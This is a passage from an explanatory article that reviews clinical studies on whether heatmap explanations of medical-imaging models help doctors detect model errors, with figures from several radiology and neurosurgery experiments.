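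Stanley, Souza and colleagues (2023), in *Towards objective and systematic evaluation of bias in artificial intelligence*, made a more controlled comparison with 2,002 artificial brain scans. They altered one brain region to represent a disease and another to represent a shortcut. The shortcut appeared in 70% of the scans with the disease and 30% of the others. The networks detected the disease more often in scans with the shortcut. Compared with networks trained on the same scans without the shortcut, the gap in detection rates was 22 percentage points when the two regions were adjacent and 17 points when they were far apart.

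Averaged SmoothGrad maps highlighted both the disease region and the shortcut region. When the team re-weighted the training cases and retrained the networks, the gap in error rates almost disappeared and the heat on the shortcut region returned to normal. Another repair method removed only part of the gap and left some of the extra heat. The changes in the maps therefore matched the changes in error rates after both repairs.

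The agreement is good evidence that SmoothGrad can track a known fault in aligned images. Stanley and colleagues knew which region to measure and how much heat it received without the shortcut, but an engineer who had only one network and didn't suspect a shortcut would know neither.

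## Do the explanations help people decide?

A doctor who reads a scan with a model's help has to know when to overrule the model, but a heatmap doesn't show which predictions are wrong. The two-pixel network labels the test images (0.5, 2) and (0.5, 3) "wolf", but only the second shows a wolf. With a black baseline, integrated gradients gives (0.25, 2) for the wrong prediction and (0.25, 3.5) for the right one, so both maps mark the snow. Someone who knows that snow is poor evidence can learn from either map to be wary of the network, but still has to look at the animal to find the mistake.

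A fair test compares people who see both a prediction and a map with people who see only the prediction, and reports results separately for the cases the model gets wrong. Most of the evidence comes from medicine.

### A biased model and 457 clinicians

In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) recruited 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. The clinicians read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, including symptoms, laboratory results and a chest X-ray. They judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was to be the cause.

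Each clinician first assessed two patients without help, then six with a model's predictions. Three predictions came from a standard model and three from one that the team had made systematically biased. The team randomly assigned 231 clinicians to see the predictions alone and 226 to see them with image explanations. Without help, the clinicians were 73.0% accurate. The table gives the change from that figure in percentage points.

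| Model | Predictions alone | Predictions and explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased | −11.3 | −9.1 |

The explanations reduced the harm from the biased model by 2.3 points, which was not statistically significant. The 95% confidence interval runs from −2.7 to 7.2 points, so the explanations could have slightly increased the harm or removed more than half of it. Even at the top of that range, clinicians with the biased model would have done worse than clinicians with no model.

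The maps contained clues that something was wrong. Michigan Engineering, part of the university where the team worked, describes a patient who did not have pneumonia. The biased model diagnosed it anyway, based on signs of age such as low bone density. The map clearly highlighted areas outside the lungs, yet some clinicians still diagnosed pneumonia. Each clinician saw only three biased predictions, which left little time to learn how the model behaved.

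### Thirty-five neurosurgeons

Jin, Fatehi and colleagues, in *Evaluating the Clinical Utility of Artificial Intelligence Assistance and its Explanation*, asked 35 Canadian neurosurgeons, most of them still in training, to read 25 MRI scans of brain tumours and tell glioblastoma, the highest grade, from lower grades. For each scan, the doctors gave their own judgement, then could revise it after seeing the model's prediction and again after seeing a SmoothGrad map. The team had chosen SmoothGrad from 16 explanation methods because it reflected the model's decisions most faithfully.

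The doctors averaged 82.5% accuracy on their own, 87.7% when they saw the model's prediction and 88.5% when they also saw the map. Only the first increase was statistically significant. The model alone was 88.0% accurate, and the doctors did not significantly outperform it at any stage.

| Correct decisions | Doctor alone | With prediction | With prediction and map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model right (670 decisions) | 576 (86%) | 612 (91%) | 616 (92%) |
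| Model wrong (89 decisions) | 50 (56%) | 42 (47%) | 43 (48%) |

After seeing the prediction, the doctors corrected 36 mistakes but also gave up eight correct answers to agree with a wrong model. The map led to 13 further changes, nine for the better and four for the worse. On the scans the model misread, the map produced a net gain of one correct decision. But the model misread only three of the 25 scans, so this is a small test of whether maps reveal errors.

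Jin and colleagues think the maps had so little effect because they only marked regions and included no reasons or descriptions of clinical features. A doctor who disagrees with the model about a tumour already knows where the tumour is but interprets its appearance differently.

### Six radiologists who followed less bad advice

In 2026 Pesapane and colleagues published a much more favourable result in *European Radiology*. According to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists*, six breast radiologists each read 200 mammograms three times, at least a month apart. They worked first without help, then with a model's advice, and finally with the advice and Grad-CAM maps. The advice was a category similar to those of BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a mammogram looks. The team shifted 30% of the recommendations by one category without telling the radiologists.

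For half of the altered recommendations, the radiologists saw the advice before making their own judgement. For the other half, they judged first and could then revise. The table shows how often the wrong advice biased their decisions.

| When the radiologist saw the advice | Without maps | With maps |
|---|---|---|
| Before judging | 36.1% (65 of 180) | 17.8% (32 of 180) |
| After judging | 33.9% (61 of 180) | 17.2% (31 of 180) |

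The maps appear to have halved the number of biased decisions. The raw counts imply that the odds of a biased decision fell by about 60% in both cases, but the team's adjusted estimates are 44% and 39%.

The maps may not account for all of the improvement, because they always came in the last round. By then, each radiologist had read every mammogram twice and received 60 altered recommendations. The month between rounds would have helped them forget individual cases, but not necessarily a growing suspicion of the advice. A comparison group that read the mammograms twice with advice but no maps would have shown how much of the improvement came from practice.

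The errors were also artificial. If the maps came from the model's original output, they could conflict with the altered advice and make the error easier to notice, for example by strongly highlighting a lesion when the advice gave a reassuring category. When a model makes its own mistake, the map and the wrong answer come from the same calculation, so they are less likely to conflict.

### Why the results differ

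Studies that randomised who saw the maps, or in what order, have been less encouraging than the mammogram study. In *Fool Me Once?*, Kayser, Menzat and colleagues (2024) showed 85 doctors and medical students 80 chest X-rays each, with advice from a model that was right 70% of the time. Each participant read 20 X-rays with no explanation, 20 with Grad-CAM maps, 20 with a written explanation and 20 with both, with the four conditions in random order. Across all cases, accuracy did not differ significantly between the conditions.

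The average hid effects in opposite directions. Three radiologists had rated how much correct clinical information each explanation contained. A good map could help when the advice was right, and a poor map could help when the advice was wrong because it gave participants a reason to doubt the advice. When a good map came with wrong advice or a poor map with right advice, participants were 4.9 percentage points less accurate than without an explanation.

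These ratings measured medical correctness, not faithfulness, which is how accurately a map shows what the model used. A faithful map can still mislead. If a model misclassifies a real shadow in the lung as bleeding, a faithful map will mark the shadow, and a doctor who sees something abnormal there may accept the wrong diagnosis.

Better maps might therefore not be enough. *The impact of AI suggestions on radiologists’ decisions* (Rezazade Mehrizi, Mol and colleagues, 2023) tested heatmaps that a senior radiologist drew by hand, rather than maps produced by an explanation method. The experiment covered 2,760 decisions by 92 radiologists, according to *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, 2026), a review of studies with clinicians. The maps did not reduce over-reliance on wrong AI suggestions, either alone or with numerical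 details about the case. However, the radiologists had to click a button to see a map, so some may not have looked.

A model's confidence may be more useful to a reader than a heatmap of what influenced its prediction. In Jungmann, Ziegelmayer and colleagues' *Algorithmic transparency and interpretability measures improve radiologists’ performance in BI-RADS 4 classification*, a heatmap alone did not improve accuracy, but a heatmap with the model's certainty raised it by 2.8%. The radiologists found the maps unintuitive because the heat lay mainly around the edge of the tumour, while they were looking at features of the lesion itself. Only four radiologists took part. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, a study of X-ray reading, accuracy generally fell when participants saw a heatmap and rose again when they saw the model's diagnosis and confidence.

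A model can also err by overlooking something, in which case its heatmap may highlight nothing. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports that the median share of cancers readers detected fell from 71% to 39% when the AI's suggestions missed them. Eye tracking showed readers also examined these cases less closely. A heatmap that marks only what the model found would not draw their attention to the missed cancers.

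People's expectations of the system probably matter too. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to make the system credible, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from about 80% to 20% among inexperienced readers, and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones. These participants had just seen ten correct suggestions, whereas Pesapane's radiologists had met many errors before they saw a map. Similarly, in the planted-shortcut tests on dog photographs, people rejected a faulty model only if they had received both a warning and an explanation based on named concepts.

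Expertise offers some protection, but the evidence on whether maps help novices more is thin. In Pesapane's study, the least experienced radiologists improved most when they judged after seeing the advice, with biased decisions falling from 41.7% to 20.0%, but there were only two people in that group. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI advice on x-rays improves interpretation among nonexperts* covers a larger study by Gaube and colleagues, in which annotated advice significantly improved X-ray reading by internal and emergency medicine physicians but helped radiologists only slightly. The advice was correct, so the study shows that non-specialists gain more from a good model but doesn't show whether they can spot a bad one.

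Results from people without medical training are harder still to apply to doctors. Ud Din and colleagues describe an experiment with 118 participants, who preferred counterfactual images to maps from LIME and layer-wise relevance propagation, and reported better understanding and more trust. But most lay people would not know that bone density is a poor reason to diagnose pneumonia, so they could not use a map to catch a model making that mistake.

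### Trust ratings and accuracy

Many studies ask clinicians whether they trust or understand an explanation instead of testing their decisions. Ud Din and colleagues found 51 studies of explanations in medical imaging, published up to November 2025, with a median of ten participants each. The table includes every kind of explanation, but only studies that explicitly measured an outcome. Of the 51 studies, 37 used heatmaps or other attributions.

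| Outcome | Studies | Positive effect |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding | 33 | 25 |
| Trust or confidence | 33 | 24 |
| Usefulness for clinical work | 22 | 20 |
| Diagnostic decisions | 34 | 23 |
| Avoiding the model's errors | 6 | 2 |

The row for diagnostic decisions overstates how much explanations help. Ud Din and colleagues count the neurosurgeon study as positive because accuracy rose from 82.5% to 88.5%, but nearly all of that increase came from the prediction rather than the explanation. They discuss this distinction elsewhere in the review, but a count of positive results can't show it. They also rate most of the studies at high risk of bias, largely because of small samples.

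Of the six studies that tested whether explanations prevent errors, two found a benefit, two found harm, one had mixed results and one found no effect. Both studies that found a benefit used explanations designed to make doctors think more carefully, so their results are not evidence that ordinary heatmaps help. One presented evidence for and against a diagnosis, and the other showed similar past cases.

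Trust and accuracy can also change independently. In an experiment on breast cancer diagnosis with 28 clinicians, which Ud Din and colleagues rate as low in risk of bias, more detailed explanations lowered accuracy and left trust unchanged. In Jin and colleagues' study, accuracy figures raised the neurosurgeons' trust in the model more than the heatmaps did. Their average trust rating, on a scale from 0 to 10, rose from 5.3 to 6.7 when they saw the figures, and was 6.6 after they had used the model's predictions and maps on the 25 scans.

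Participants in the chest X-ray study by Kayser and colleagues liked written explanations best and ranked heatmaps last, below no explanation. They judged the model with heatmaps to be 17% less accurate than the one with written explanations, although the two were equally accurate. Yet when the model's advice was wrong, participants were 6.2 percentage points less accurate with the written explanations they preferred than with heatmaps.

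More trust in the model helps when the model is right and the doctor would otherwise have been wrong, but does harm in the reverse case. An average trust score combines both cases, so a study needs to report how often people follow the model in each.

Laboratory results may not carry over to a busy hospital either. Ud Din and colleagues describe two clinical trials with different results. In an emergency department, 45 physicians saw a model's predictions for COVID-19 with Grad-CAM maps and did not change their diagnoses. In a trial at three centres, doctors graded narrowed neck arteries more accurately when they had real-time explanations.

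### Who can use results about a population

A clinician with one patient needs to know whether this prediction is right, which can't be determined from a population's error rate. Error rates are more useful to the person who decides how the park uses the wolf network. In the earlier example of 100 photographs, the network makes six mistakes on the 20 snowy ones and four on the rest. A ranger who checks every snowy photograph reviews a fifth of the pictures and can catch 60% of the errors. The park can use re-weighting to estimate how much checking to plan for if snow becomes more common.

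Auditors and regulators also make decisions about many cases at once. Jabbour and colleagues note that recent regulatory guidance had called for explanations as a way to limit the harm from a model's errors. A regulator might also want results across the whole patient population. Their biased model, for example, treated signs of age as evidence of pneumonia. Because hospitals record patients' ages, a table of false alarms by age would probably have exposed the fault before any clinician used the model. With the heatmaps, each clinician had to notice it one patient at a time.

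Developers can use all three families because they can test what the explanations suggest. If a pixel map marks a hospital tag, a developer can erase the tag and run the network again. If a class activation map highlights the background, the developer can collect pictures with other backgrounds and compare the error rates. A clinician usually has neither the time nor the access for such checks, and uses a class activation map mainly to find regions worth a second look. The map's value to a clinician therefore depends on how accurately it localises, and in the chest X-ray benchmark the maps were less accurate than radiologists.

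Studies of clinicians don't show whether people make better decisions with population results. Ud Din and colleagues' review of how clinicians respond to explanations lists 33 explanation methods, none of which is a re-weighting curve or a table of errors by subgroup. The closest evidence is the earlier experiment with computer science students, who had to work out what the photographs in each group had in common. An auditor reading a table of errors by age or hospital already knows what defines each group, and the harder judgement is whether a difference in error rates is large enough to act on.
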